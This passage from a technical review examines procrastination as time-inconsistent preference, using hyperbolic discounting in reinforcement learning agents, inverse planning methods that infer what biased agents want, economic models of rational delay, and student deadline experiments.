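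These later papers describe such an agent as capturing preference reversals, meaning that it may take $1 today over $1.10 tomorrow but choose the $1.10 if both dates are pushed back a year. The agent treats the two pairs of offers differently, but its choice within each pair never changes.

Counting delays from the start makes sense if discounting represents a risk of losing the reward. Schultheis and colleagues show that hyperbolic weights arise when the risk per step is constant but unknown. An agent that has survived 30 steps has learned that the risk is probably low. With k = 1, its chance of surviving the next step is 31/32, but an agent that resets its delays still acts as if the chance were 1/2.

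Moghimi and colleagues compared the two approaches on 50 Atari games with the same hyperbolic discounting. The time-consistent version scored higher in 39 of them, with a median improvement of about 18%. It also did considerably better than a resetting agent that also had a clock, so the clock alone doesn't explain the result. But game scores don't show how often the resetting agent formed a plan and then dropped it.

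In a second experiment, an agent invested money toward an early goal and a later one. When the later goal was worth twice as much, hyperbolic agents reached the early goal noticeably more often than exponential ones. This shows impatience, but an agent that had planned from the start to take the early goal would behave the same way.

### Tests with deadlines and changing horizons

A learning program with ordinary discounting should not procrastinate, and a small test supports this. *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024) uses a four-day task in which a student must submit a report while a theater shows a better film each day. The reinforcement learning policy acted consistently over time. To imitate procrastinating students, the researchers had to add demonstrations generated by a language model.

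*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a program that adjusts how far ahead it looks. It learns values for several discount factors and mixes those values differently in different states. In one gridworld, a jackpot worth 36 disappears after 2,116 steps, while eight small rewards worth 4 in total remain available. The program learned to fetch the jackpot first in all ten runs, though it was less reliable at collecting the small rewards afterwards.

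The mixture depends on the agent's position, so the weight of a future reward could change as the agent moves, which might lead it to abandon a plan. But the training pushes the mixed values toward the undiscounted total, which should make this less likely. Samiei and colleagues measured how much reward the agent collected but did not test whether it abandoned plans.

The main experiments of Fedus, Moghimi, Samiei and their colleagues therefore do not show whether their learning agents procrastinate. To find out, a researcher would need to compare what an agent plans with what it later does, as Lamont and colleagues did. This is harder with a learned policy, which may store only the value of the next action and no explicit plan.

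### Learning to plan around one's later selves

Other researchers want a learning agent to become sophisticated. They treat each time step as a separate player and look for an equilibrium, a policy in which no player would gain by changing its action alone. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress on learning such policies in continuous time as very limited, because almost all existing methods assume time-consistent preferences. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) studies when equilibria exist in step-by-step decision problems and how to reach them by repeatedly improving a policy.

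In ordinary reinforcement learning, each exact update produces a policy at least as good as the last. *A non-zero-sum game with reinforcement learning under mean-variance framework* (2025) notes that time-inconsistent problems lose this guarantee. The inconsistency in that paper comes from investors' dislike of variable returns rather than from discounting, but the difficulty is the same. A change that suits the agent on day 5 may make waiting more attractive on day 4, and the agent on day 1 may prefer the old policy. The paper's learned policies came close to the theoretical solution when the starting values were suitable, but the results depended more on the choice of settings than in ordinary reinforcement learning.

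## Can an observer work out what a procrastinator wants?

So far, the agent's utilities and discount rate were given, and the task was to calculate its actions. An observer has the reverse problem of inferring the utilities from the actions, which computer scientists call inverse planning or inverse reinforcement learning. Most methods assume that the agent acts optimally apart from random noise, which leads to mistakes when an agent repeatedly fails to do what it values. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model might predict the smoking well but infer the wrong values.

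Their method treats the agent's biases and false beliefs as further unknowns. A candidate agent θ consists of utilities U, beliefs about the world (such as whether a shop is open), a discount rate k, a noise level α and a type Y, which is undiscounted, naive or sophisticated. After the observer has seen the actions a₀ to a_T, the probability of each candidate is

P(θ | a₀, …, a_T) ∝ P(a₀, …, a_T | θ) × P(θ)

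The last term, the prior, is the probability of that candidate before any evidence. The term before it, the likelihood, is the probability that such an agent would take exactly these actions. The program finds the likelihood by multiplying the softmax probabilities of the individual steps. It does this for every candidate on a list and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior.

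### Eight days of waiting

The textbook by Evans and his co-authors applies this method to the nine-day task. The observer knows that doing the work takes 1 off the agent's utility and that each day of waiting takes 0.1 off the reward. She doesn't know the reward R (eight possible values from 0.5 to 8) or the noise level (five possible values).

The textbook compares an optimal model, which assumes that the agent doesn't discount, with a discounting model, which also allows naive agents with k = 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. The agent waits for eight days, which leaves one useful day. The optimal model gives a probability of 0.005 that the agent will do the work on that day, and the discounting model gives about 0.2.

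The optimal model's figure is so low because an undiscounted agent would have gained by working on day 1 if the reward were 2 or more, and only a very noisy agent would miss that opportunity eight times. The model therefore assigns about 99% probability to a reward of 0.5, which is too small to make the work worthwhile. The remaining 0.005 comes almost entirely from very noisy agents.

Without noise, the discounting model gives a probability of 0.25 that the agent works on day 9 after waiting eight days. The wait rules out the 24 of 40 combinations of reward and discount rate in which the agent would have worked on day 1, and four of the remaining 16 lead to work on day 9. Noise lowers the probability to about 0.2.

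The figure is no higher because the agent never works in twelve of the combinations. In five of them, the reward is too small to justify the work. In the other seven, the job is worth doing, but the agent discounts so steeply that it wouldn't work even on the last day. The result also depends on which discount rates the observer considers. Without k = 4 on the list, only one of the eight remaining combinations would lead to work on day 9, a probability of 0.125 before noise.

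Suppose the agent then does the work on day 9. An observer using the optimal model must revise their conclusions completely and infer that the reward is much larger than the cost and the agent is extremely noisy, because only the two noisiest settings make eight missed opportunities at all likely. An observer using the discounting model barely changes their estimate of the noise. They rule out the twelve combinations in which the agent never works, which raises the average reward from about 3 to 6.25 in the noise-free version. With the textbook's full lists of values, the whole sequence of actions is roughly a hundred times as probable under the discounting model as under the optimal one.

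The four remaining combinations are a reward of 4 with k = 2 and rewards of 6, 7 and 8 with k = 4. The observer therefore can't tell whether the agent has a moderate bias and a moderate reward, or a stronger bias and a larger reward.

If an observer already knew an agent's bias, the bias could help her work out what the agent wants. An undiscounted agent works on day 1 for any reward above 1, so its choice reveals little about the size of the reward. A naive agent with k = 2 reveals more, because the size of the reward determines whether it works on day 1, on day 9 or never. *Human irrationality* (2021) illustrates the same point with an agent near a hole. A rational agent moves away from the hole whatever its preferences, but an overly optimistic one takes the risk and heads for the reward it values more.

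### What the walks past the donut shop reveal

The shop map gives an observer more varied evidence than a row of identical waits. In their first example, Evans and colleagues assume that the agent knows the area and that the two donut shops are equally good. If the agent sets off along the direct road to the cafe and then turns into D2, the posterior favors the explanations that it is very noisy or that it is naive. If it is naive, it must value the cafe more than the donuts, because it set out for the cafe, but not by enough to make it walk past D2.

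In the smaller worked example from the shop map, with k = 1, a naive agent ends up at D2 only if the cafe's second payoff is between 17.5 and 20.83. Since the first payoff is −10, the cafe is worth between 7.5 and 10.83 without discounting, compared with 0 for the donuts. An observer who knows the agent's type and discount rate can therefore watch it eat a donut and correctly conclude that the cafe is worth more to it without discounting.

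In the second example, the agent may have false beliefs. It takes the longer road to the cafe, passing the noodle shop, which is closed. A sophisticated agent might take this road to avoid the donuts, but an agent that wanted noodles and didn't know about the closure would take it too. In the posterior, the value the agent places on noodles therefore depends on what it believed about the shop. If it was confident that the shop was open, the path is most likely when it values noodles highly. If it knew the shop was closed, the value of noodles doesn't affect how likely the path is.

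The discount rate and the value of the cafe are also linked, because the detour is most likely when the cafe's attraction and the steepness of the discounting are in balance.

The third example combines three walks. The agent eats at the donut chain twice and at the cafe once, when it takes the longer road. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe, even though it ate at the donut chain more often. The agent may have given in to temptation on the two donut visits, and it seems to have taken the long walk to avoid temptation. The probability rises if the prior makes high noise less likely. A model that assumes no time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the long walk as noise, so its predictions of later choices are vague.

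### Do people draw the same conclusions?

Evans and colleagues tested whether people interpret these walks as their model does. In the first study, 120 participants were split into two groups, one judging the naive walk and the other the sophisticated walk. Participants had already seen the agent go efficiently to the cafe twice, and they knew it was well informed. They then rated four explanations from 1 to 3. Both groups gave the highest rating to the explanation involving temptation, which the agent either gave in to or avoided. They gave lower ratings to the explanations that the agent wanted variety, a long walk or simply a donut.

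This study's design favored time inconsistency as an explanation. The earlier walks had already shown a preference for the cafe, and the researchers supplied the explanations, although they took them from common answers in a pilot study.

In the second study, participants saw no earlier walks and weren't told whether the agent knew the area. Thirty-one people explained the naive walk in their own words, and 40 explained the sophisticated one. The researchers sorted the answers into categories that matched parts of the model. Few answers fell outside these categories, and the three leading explanations were the same for people and the model.

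However, false beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above time inconsistency as explanations. One participant thought the agent hadn't known about the closer donut shop, and another thought it might like the second one more. On the longer road, the agent might have been heading for the noodle shop and found it closed. The model ranks time inconsistency lower because even a naive or sophisticated agent takes these paths only within a narrow range of utilities. A single walk without background information is therefore poor evidence of a self-control problem.

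In the third study, 50 people saw the three walks, with two visits to the donut chain and one to the cafe. 54% of them inferred that the agent preferred the cafe, close to the model's probability of 0.59. The paper gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points, but the usual 95% margin for 50 participants would be about 14. Either margin includes an even split, so the study doesn't show that most people would infer that the agent preferred the cafe. It does suggest that many people don't simply count visits, since the donut chain had more.

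Agreement with human judges also doesn't show that an inference is correct, because the judges and the model could share mistaken assumptions about temptation. Evans and colleagues name a better standard than human judgment as a priority for later work.

### Two systems with different goals

Hyperbolic discounting is only one way to model temptation. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) models an agent that combines an impulsive system with a deliberate one. The impulsive system assigns a reward of 1 to a donut and 0 to a kale smoothie, while the deliberate system assigns −1 to the donut and 1 to the smoothie. The deliberate system controls the choice, but overriding the impulsive system incurs a penalty determined by a parameter ψ.

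If ψ = 3, eating the donut now is worth −1 and eating the kale now is worth 1 − 3 = −2, so the agent eats the donut. For a snack tomorrow, the impulsive system's values are multiplied by 0.6 and the deliberate system's by 0.99. The donut is then worth −0.99 and the kale 0.99 − 1.8 = −0.81, so the agent would commit to the kale. With these discount factors, the reversal occurs for any ψ between 2 and 3.3.

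Peysakhovich places the donut and the kale on a grid and sets ψ to 5. Agents that start far from the donut walk around it to reach the kale, but those that start close eat it. He tests two versions of the impulsive system. The unaware version assumes its preferred action will be taken at every later step, while the aware version foresees the compromise.

For each version, he generated 50 noisy walks from every starting cell and gave the inference programs the true discount rates. A program that modeled the agents as rational inferred that both liked donuts, because under that assumption nothing else could explain why they ate donuts when they started nearby. An assistant relying on this result might offer a donut to someone whose deliberate system favors having nothing.

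Programs with the correct version of the model inferred that only the impulsive system liked donuts. When the version was wrong, the aware model still ranked the foods correctly from unaware agents' data, but the unaware model produced the wrong conclusion from the aware agents' walks. Allowing for a bias therefore does not guarantee a better inference if the observer chooses the wrong bias.

Peysakhovich treats the deliberate system's reward as what the person truly wants. The behavior doesn't establish this, and an observer who knew both rewards exactly would still have to choose. *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* describes an agent whose short-term reward fades much faster with distance than its long-term reward, and considers three ways to make its preferences consistent:

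- Keep the weights the agent has at the start. The short-term reward then soon counts for almost nothing, so the agent gives up its pleasures.
- Let both rewards fade at the same rate. Short-term pleasures then have far more influence on long-term plans than before.
- Choose new weights that preserve roughly the agent's usual mixture of achievements and indulgences, but let it obtain them more efficiently.

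The third option treats an occasional donut as part of the life the person wants, whereas the first treats it as a mistake.

### Separating goals from biases

An observer can't avoid these choices by learning the bias from the data without further assumptions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why. It divides an agent into a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns rewards into behavior. For any reward function and any pattern of behavior, some planner turns that reward function into that behavior.

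The naive agent that works on day 9 could therefore have many other explanations:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Naive hyperbolic discounting with k = 2 | 4.5 for the finished job, −1 for the work |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent actually does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent actually does, 0 for anything else |
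| Follows a fixed schedule regardless of reward | None |

All four explanations predict the same actions. More observations don't help to tell them apart, because one can extend each of the last three to cover whatever the agent does next. The first explanation also has an equivalent with the signs reversed, since an agent that pursues a reward R with a given planner behaves exactly like one that has the reward −R and a planner that treats rewards as penalties and penalties as rewards.

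When many explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given a program for the behavior, the last three explanations in the table need only a few extra instructions, so they are close to the simplest possible. A reasonable account of a person must also specify which of her actions are biased and how large each bias is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes much more information, and conclude that preferring simpler explanations means preferring the wrong ones.

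One objection is that this last step has not been proved. The reasonable account may be complicated, but so is human behavior, and the shortest program that produces the behavior might contain the person's actual goals and biases. A preference for simplicity would then select them. The argument for this step could also count against ordinary science, since a physicist could always replace a law of nature with a list of everything that happens.

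The objection is somewhat convincing against the fixed schedule and the rewards for doing whatever one does. It is less convincing against the reversed signs, because the original and its reversed version are almost equally simple. To choose between them, an observer needs some assumption, such as that people are usually better than random at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and say that an observer can't derive them from observation alone. Evans and colleagues' list of agent types is another such assumption.

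### Learning the bias with minimal assumptions

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well a program can infer what an agent wants under weaker assumptions. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, predicting what the agent will do given a map and a set of rewards. Once the network imitates the agent, the program can keep the network fixed and adjust the rewards on a new map until the predictions match the observed behavior.

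All versions assume the agent plans the same way on similar maps. The first also requires maps where the observer already knows the rewards. The second needs no known rewards but assumes the agent is close to optimal, so it starts with a network trained on simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

The tests used random 14 × 14 gridworlds with seven rewarding or penalizing squares, and 8,000 demonstrations for each kind of agent. The score is the reward that an optimal planner earns by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column shows the scores when the network is replaced with an exact planner that doesn't allow for any bias.

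| Agent | Network that assumes an optimal agent | Network that learns the bias, some rewards known | Network that learns the bias, no rewards known | Exact planner, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 96.7 |
| Naive with noise | 52.8 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Sophisticated with noise | 51.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 | 48.0 |

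Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the bias helps, but that a neural planner's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit. This is true for the agents without noise, since the exact planner scored about 96% on naive and sophisticated agents even though it ignored their bias. For the noisy agents, learning the bias worked far better than assuming optimal behavior, though much of the improvement may come from learning about the noise rather than the time inconsistency.

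The bias probably mattered little because of the maps. Shah and colleagues suggest that an observer who assumes optimal behavior can still identify the best square if the agent eventually reaches it. A random grid will rarely have payoffs as finely balanced as those on the shop map, where the naive agent never reaches the place it set out for.

When the initial training on optimal agents was removed, the score for naive agents fell from 87.5% to 2.6%, so the inferred rewards were almost useless. But the program became better at predicting the agent's actions on new maps, with its accuracy rising from about 62% to 71%. This is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe, where a program can predict an agent's actions well while being almost entirely wrong about what the agent wants.

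### When the observer knows the bias

Even with unlimited observations, an observer may be unable to work out what an agent would do without its bias. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that this is true even if the observer knows exactly how the agent discounts, whether it is naive and how noisy it is.

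In one example, buying a gym membership gives a reward of −1, exercising gives −16, and the benefit of 30 comes one step after exercising. The agent can instead go home at either step for a reward of 0. With k = 1, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once the agent is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. The naive agent buys a membership and then goes home, and the sophisticated agent never buys one. A resolute agent, which sticks to its initial ranking, buys the membership and exercises.

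To see the difficulty, suppose a second naive agent has the same k but different rewards. It enjoys buying the membership, mildly dislikes exercising and gets no benefit from exercise.

| | Wants the benefits of exercise | Likes signing up |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Later benefit | 30 | 0 |
| Value of buying, seen at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, seen at the gym | −1 | −1 |
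| Undiscounted total with exercise | 13 | 0 |
| Undiscounted total without exercise | −1 | 1 |

Both agents see the same advantage in buying and the same disadvantage in exercising, so they choose each action with the same probability, even with softmax noise. But the agent in the first column planned to exercise and then didn't, while the agent in the second always planned to go home. Pressure to exercise would help the first agent, judged by its undiscounted ranking, and harm the second.

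Skalse and Abate show that this ambiguity is very common. In almost any environment that must end after a limited number of steps, every reward function has an alternative that produces the same behavior in the observed agent but different behavior under another discount function. The main condition is that the two discount functions weight the next step differently. The proof covers naive, sophisticated and resolute agents, and the other discount function can be exponential.

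The designer of a toy environment can sometimes settle the question with a second environment. If the gym's benefit arrived at the same time as the effort, the first agent would value exercising at −16 + 30 = 14 and would stay, while the second would still go home. This works because the observer knows the planner. Otherwise, Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would apply to the new observations too.

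### When the cost of the work is unknown

In the deadline task, the observer knew that the work had the same cost every day. With people, she often sees only when they finish, and someone may reasonably wait because tomorrow could be easier. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) studies what she can infer if the cost or benefit of doing the job changes randomly from day to day.

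Suppose someone must do a job today or tomorrow, and on each day it takes either 4 or 16 units of effort, with equal probability. Tomorrow's average is then 10. A time-consistent person does the job today if it takes 4 units and waits if it takes 16. A person with β = ½ and δ = 1 counts tomorrow's average as only 5, but makes the same choices. Both finish today half of the time, so an observer can't tell them apart by when they finish.

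If the cost were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20, the time-consistent person would still work today half the time, but the biased person would do so only a quarter of the time. An observer who knows how costs vary could then tell the two apart over many trials. Without that knowledge, she couldn't tell whether a low completion rate came from a bias or from a different distribution of costs.

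Heidhues and Strack prove a much more general result. Suppose the probability of finishing, among agents who haven't yet finished, never falls as the deadline approaches. Then for any β and δ, some distribution of payoffs that stays the same every day would produce exactly the observed pattern, whether the agent is sophisticated or fully naive. An observer therefore can't infer anything about the agent's patience, bias or foresight from timing alone.

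Assuming a standard shape for the payoff distribution can give a precise but wrong answer. In one example, a time-consistent agent has five days to finish, and its payoffs follow a uniform distribution. The observer knows the average payoff, its standard deviation, δ and the exact probability of finishing on each day. Her best estimate of β is about 0.82 if she assumes a normal distribution and about 0.56 if she assumes an extreme value distribution, but the true value is 1. Several of the wrong models fit the data almost perfectly.

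An observer can separate impatience from the hope of an easier day if she also knows how much a sophisticated agent would pay each day to keep the option of finishing later. In the same example, she still learns little about β from five days of such data, but 20 days let her narrow β to a small range if she already knows δ.

The economists Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider point out that Heidhues and Strack consider a fixed environment with a single deadline. A researcher can avoid the problem more directly by setting the costs herself, as in the nine-day task.

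## When is waiting rational, and what do data from people add?

In the nine-day task, waiting could only lower the payoff, so an agent that did the work on the last day had made a mistake. Outside the laboratory, there can often be good reasons to wait until close to a deadline. In several models, agents that never break a plan still do the work late, and their schedules can look much like a procrastinator's.

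### A rush that was planned from the start

Fischer (1999), in *Read This Paper Later*, treats a student's free time before a deadline as an exhaustible resource, like the oil in a well. A student who has ten free hours on each of five days and owes 20 hours of work has 30 hours of leisure to spread over those days. If l hours of leisure in a day are worth ln(l), each extra hour that day adds less than the one before.

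The best plan makes one more hour of leisure equally valuable, after discounting, on every day:

δᵗ/lₜ = λ

Here t counts the days from the start, and λ is a constant that makes the hours add up. Leisure therefore shrinks by the factor δ from one day to the next, and work takes up the freed hours. But on any day when the student would like more than ten hours of leisure, she takes all ten and does no work.

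The table compares two consistent students with a present-biased one. It shows hours of work.

| Day | Consistent, δ = 1 | Consistent, δ = 0.7 | Present-biased, β = ½, δ = 1 | What the naive present-biased student planned on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.1 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 6.1 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 7.3 | 8 | 5 |

The student with δ = 0.7 leaves more than a third of the work until the last day, as she intended. If she plans again on day 3, she divides her remaining 12.1 hours of leisure in the same proportions and arrives at the same schedule. The naive present-biased student intended to work five hours a day from day 2, but on day 2 he works two hours and plans six a day for the rest of the week. On day 3 he works four.

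An observer with only a log of hours could hardly tell these two students apart. With logarithmic utility, the observer also couldn't tell a naive student from a sophisticated one with the same β, because both work the same hours. The only difference is that the sophisticated student expected to work those hours.

The time-consistent explanation requires extreme impatience, though. With δ = 0.7 per day, a pleasure thirty days away counts for about 1/44,000 of the same pleasure today. Even in Fischer's much milder example, where leisure falls by only 1% a day, the student's discount rate would be nearly 3,800% a year, whereas the higher estimates from actual purchases are around 300%. Other features of the work, such as its unpleasantness or a fixed effort needed to get started, can steepen the schedule without so much impatience.

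Fischer also explains why impatient students miss more deadlines, even if they estimate the work as accurately as other students. Suppose a student must finish a literature search before she can tell how long the paper will take to write. An impatient student finishes the search later, so she has less time left if the paper turns out to be long.

This model can't explain why people want to change. Fischer cites a survey in which 65% of students said they wanted to procrastinate less on term papers. A student who wants to behave differently next term but expects that she won't has a self-control problem that no consistent agent would have. Wishing at the end of term that she had already done more doesn't show such a problem, because any tired student would wish that.

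### Waiting for an easier day

A consistent agent can also delay in the hope of an easier day. In *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, Bisin and Hyndman (2020) call this the option value of waiting. Suppose someone who doesn't discount must do a job within five days, and each morning she learns how much effort it would take that day, with any amount between 0 and 10 equally likely.

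On day 5 she has to accept whatever comes, which is 5 on average. On day 4 she therefore works only if the job takes less than 5. This choice brings her expected effort, as seen from day 3, down to 3.75, which becomes the limit for day 3. Working back in this way gives the full plan:

| Day | Works if the effort is below | Chance of working, if the job is still undone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 26% |
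| 2 | 3.0 | 30% |
| 3 | 3.75 | 38% |
| 4 | 5 | 50% |
| 5 | Any amount | 100% |

Her expected effort is 2.25, compared with 5 if she always worked on day 1.

A present-biased agent's chance of working can rise in almost the same way as a consistent agent's. In Heidhues and Strack's example, someone must pay a parking fine within thirty days or lose a further 5, and the hassle of paying varies from day to day. They compare a consistent agent with a sophisticated one whose β is 0.8 and whose hassle follows a slightly different distribution. If the fine is still unpaid on the last day, each agent has about a 73% chance of paying it. Their chances of paying differ by less than half a percentage point on every day.

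### Effort that is cheaper in one go

In the first example, the student preferred to spread her work because a long day hurt more than two short ones. Zhang and Ma (2019), in *Procrastination in Rational Agents*, also study the opposite case. In their model, an agent decides each day how much of a job to do, and doing a share a of it has a cost of c·a^λ. If λ is below 1, the cost curve is concave, so each additional bit of work in a day adds less cost than the one before.

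In one of their examples, doing the job in a single day costs 0.4, while splitting it equally over two days costs 0.57. The agent should therefore do everything on one day, and the best day depends on when the reward arrives. Suppose the reward arrives only after a six-day deadline, and γ = 0.9. The reward is worth the same whichever day the agent works, but the cost, as seen from day 1, falls from 0.4 if it works immediately to 0.24 if it works on day 6. The agent plans to do everything on day 6, and it does. If the reward arrived on the day the work was done, the agent would do everything on day 1.

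When λ is above 1, the cost curve is convex, so spreading the work over several days lowers the total cost. With λ = 2, splitting the work equally over six days reduces the total cost to a sixth of that of doing it all in one day. Zhang and Ma's agents then mostly work steadily or do a little more each day, as Fischer's student does.

A perfectionist with a convex cost may never start. Zhang and Ma model perfectionism as a reward that stays close to zero until the work is almost complete. In their example, finishing the job earns 1, but doing it all in one day costs 2 and spreading it evenly costs 1.17. Doing a small part earns 0.01 and costs 0.1. Each option costs more than it earns, so the best choice is to do nothing. With more days to spread the work over, the same agent would do it.

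### Seven hours of experiments in one semester

To test such models, researchers need records of when people do work that comes in small units and carries no bonus for finishing early. Zhang and Ma (2024), in *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, used such records from an introductory psychology course at New York University. To get credit, each student had to participate in seven hours of experiments during the 109-day semester. Most sessions lasted half an hour or an hour, there were plenty of them, and the university's system recorded the date of each.

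Two weeks after the semester, 194 students, about a quarter of the class, completed an online study. They made 51 choices between money today and a larger sum up to 180 days later, and one of these choices could determine a real payment. Zhang and Ma estimated a hyperbolic discount rate for each student. For the main analysis, they kept only students who had met the requirement without exceeding it, which left 84 after quality checks.

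They measured procrastination as the average day on which a student completed each half-hour of work. This ranged from day 19 to day 101 and averaged about day 50. Students who discounted future money more steeply worked later, with a correlation of 0.28 (p = 0.009). Differences in discounting therefore account for about 8% of the variation in timing.

When the day of the final session was used instead of the average day, the correlation was 0.21 and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.061). Zhang and Ma suggest that the average day may be the more sensitive measure. But with 84 students, the 95% interval is about 0.07 to 0.47 for the first correlation and about 0 to 0.41 for the second, so the two results are compatible with the same underlying relationship.

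The correlation is with impatience, which needn't involve inconsistency. Every choice in the money task included a payment today, so no student could reverse a ranking of two future payments. Fischer's impatient but consistent student would contribute to a positive correlation too. The sample may also understate the problem, because it left out the 21 students who completed fewer than seven hours, although some of them had done a written assignment instead.

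### Several causes for the same pattern

Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, reanalyzed these records for the 173 students who had completed at least seven hours. They distinguish three kinds of procrastination:

- keeping to a planned delay that leaves too little time;
- putting work off despite having intended to do it sooner;
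- never settling on a time to act.

Only the second matches the definition used here, since the other two involve no broken plan.

Chebolu and Dayan simulated a mechanism for each kind. For the first, they used ordinary exponential discounting with a reward at the end of the semester. An agent with γ = 0.9 per week puts the work off until the end, and the more reliably it completes the work it attempts, the later it can start.

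For the second, they used separate exponential discount factors for effort and reward. Combining them makes the agent's preferences inconsistent over time, although neither factor would do so alone. Suppose a job takes 1 unit of effort and gives a reward of 2 on the same day, and each week of delay multiplies the effort by 0.5 and the reward by 0.9. Doing the job now is worth 1.00, next week 1.30, in two weeks 1.37 and in three weeks 1.33. The agent plans to do it in two weeks, but when that time comes it makes the same calculation and postpones again. In Chebolu and Dayan's simulation, an agent of this kind postponed its start in the same way until the semester was nearly over. The agent doesn't delay if the reward is large enough, which in this example means more than 5.

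The third mechanism has no discounting. Dull experiments are always available, and each week there is a 5% chance that an interesting one with an extra reward turns up. An agent that doesn't discount loses nothing by waiting, and has about a 54% chance of seeing an interesting experiment by the last of the 16 weeks. If the agent instead discounts with γ = 0.9 and gets credit as soon as it meets the requirement, it takes the dull experiments immediately. The delay in this model therefore comes from patience rather than from impatience, as it did in the first model.

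The students' records fell into eight clusters, which Chebolu and Dayan group into five styles. The table lists the main mechanisms that reproduced each style.

| When students worked | Mechanisms that produced a similar pattern |
|---|---|
| Early | No discounting, or credit that feels real as soon as the requirement is met |
| Steadily | Convex effort costs |
| At the beginning and the end | Interesting experiments that soon disappear, or effort discounted somewhat more steeply than reward |
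| Mostly in one stretch in between | Underestimating one's own efficiency, or waiting for interesting experiments |
| Near the deadline | Exponential discounting with a late reward, effort discounted much more steeply than reward, or waiting for interesting experiments |

Only one of the three explanations for work near the deadline, the one with two discount factors, involves a broken plan. Some students' comments support the other two. A few said the consequences had seemed too distant to motivate them, and others said they had waited for studies that interested them. Chebolu and Dayan compared the curves by eye and did not fit the models to individual students, so the table can't show how many students each mechanism applies to.

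Zhang and Ma found that students who discounted more steeply tended to work later. If most late students had been patiently waiting for something interesting, the steeper discounters should have worked earlier. Impatience with a distant reward therefore seems to be the more common cause of lateness, although a correlation of 0.28 leaves room for many late students who were patient.

There is also some evidence for the mechanism with two discount factors. Le Bouc and Pessiglione (2022), in *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior*, measured how steeply about 40 people discounted rewards, punishments and effort. Only effort discounting predicted how often they chose "tomorrow" over "now" in a laboratory task, and only it predicted how long they took to return administrative forms. The laboratory result is partly circular, since preferring to make an effort tomorrow is close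 to what an effort discount rate measures. The forms are a more independent test, but returning them late doesn't show that a person had planned to send them sooner.

### People in smaller planning tasks

Newer experiments give people tasks that are closer to the toy environments. In *The Dynamic Nature of Procrastination*, 611 people had a week to work through an online reading task at their own pace. The researchers fitted two models to each person's progress. One computes the exact value of working now by calculating backward from the end of the week, and the other estimates it by simulating future progress. Chebolu and Dayan recommend controlled reading experiments like this because all the work is equally dull and the reward comes at a known time, which removes two of the innocent explanations for delay.

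*The Timing of Suboptimality* gave people a choice between a task with an immediate reward and one with a delayed payoff. When participants knew how much time they had, they split it between the tasks in a way that was close to mathematically optimal. The preprint attributes procrastination to uncertainty about the time available, which makes the best split too hard to calculate. If that is right, people should procrastinate less in a gridworld that displays the number of steps left than in ordinary life, so good performance there would be weak evidence that a person has no trouble with deadlines elsewhere.

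### Deadlines that people set for themselves

A person's request for an earlier deadline can provide information that completion times don't. Bisin and Hyndman asked students to alphabetize lists of 150 or 200 words online. Students had either one week to do one list for $20 or two weeks to do up to three lists for $15 each. Some could set themselves earlier, binding deadlines and earned nothing for a list they finished late.

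Among students with one list, 31% set an earlier deadline. With three lists, between 33% and 62% did so for the first list, depending on the session. An agent with consistent preferences and correct expectations would never do this, because an earlier deadline only removes chances to work on an easier day.

Present bias doesn't always create a demand for deadlines either. Heidhues and Strack prove that even a sophisticated present-biased agent prefers the latest possible deadline if each day's effort is drawn independently from the same distribution. In Bisin and Hyndman's own model, today's effort can affect tomorrow's likely effort, and an earlier deadline can help when it does.

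The deadlines did not improve the results:

| Deadlines before the final one | One list: completed | Three lists: share completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.0% |
| Set by the student | 57.1% | 36.8% |
| Set by the experimenters | Not tested | 40.6% |

The difference for one list was not statistically significant. With three lists, students who could set their own deadlines completed significantly fewer than students without deadlines.

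Bisin and Hyndman then used survey answers to predict which students would set a deadline, and labeled the likely ones present-biased. These students finished later than the others when they had one list, but not when they had three. Bisin and Hyndman conclude that repeated tasks helped these students control themselves. This conclusion depends on the label, which is open to doubt. Students who set deadlines described themselves as less conscientious, but they also had more minor assignments and spent more time socializing. The students labeled present-biased may have finished late because they were busy and rarely had an easy day to do the work.

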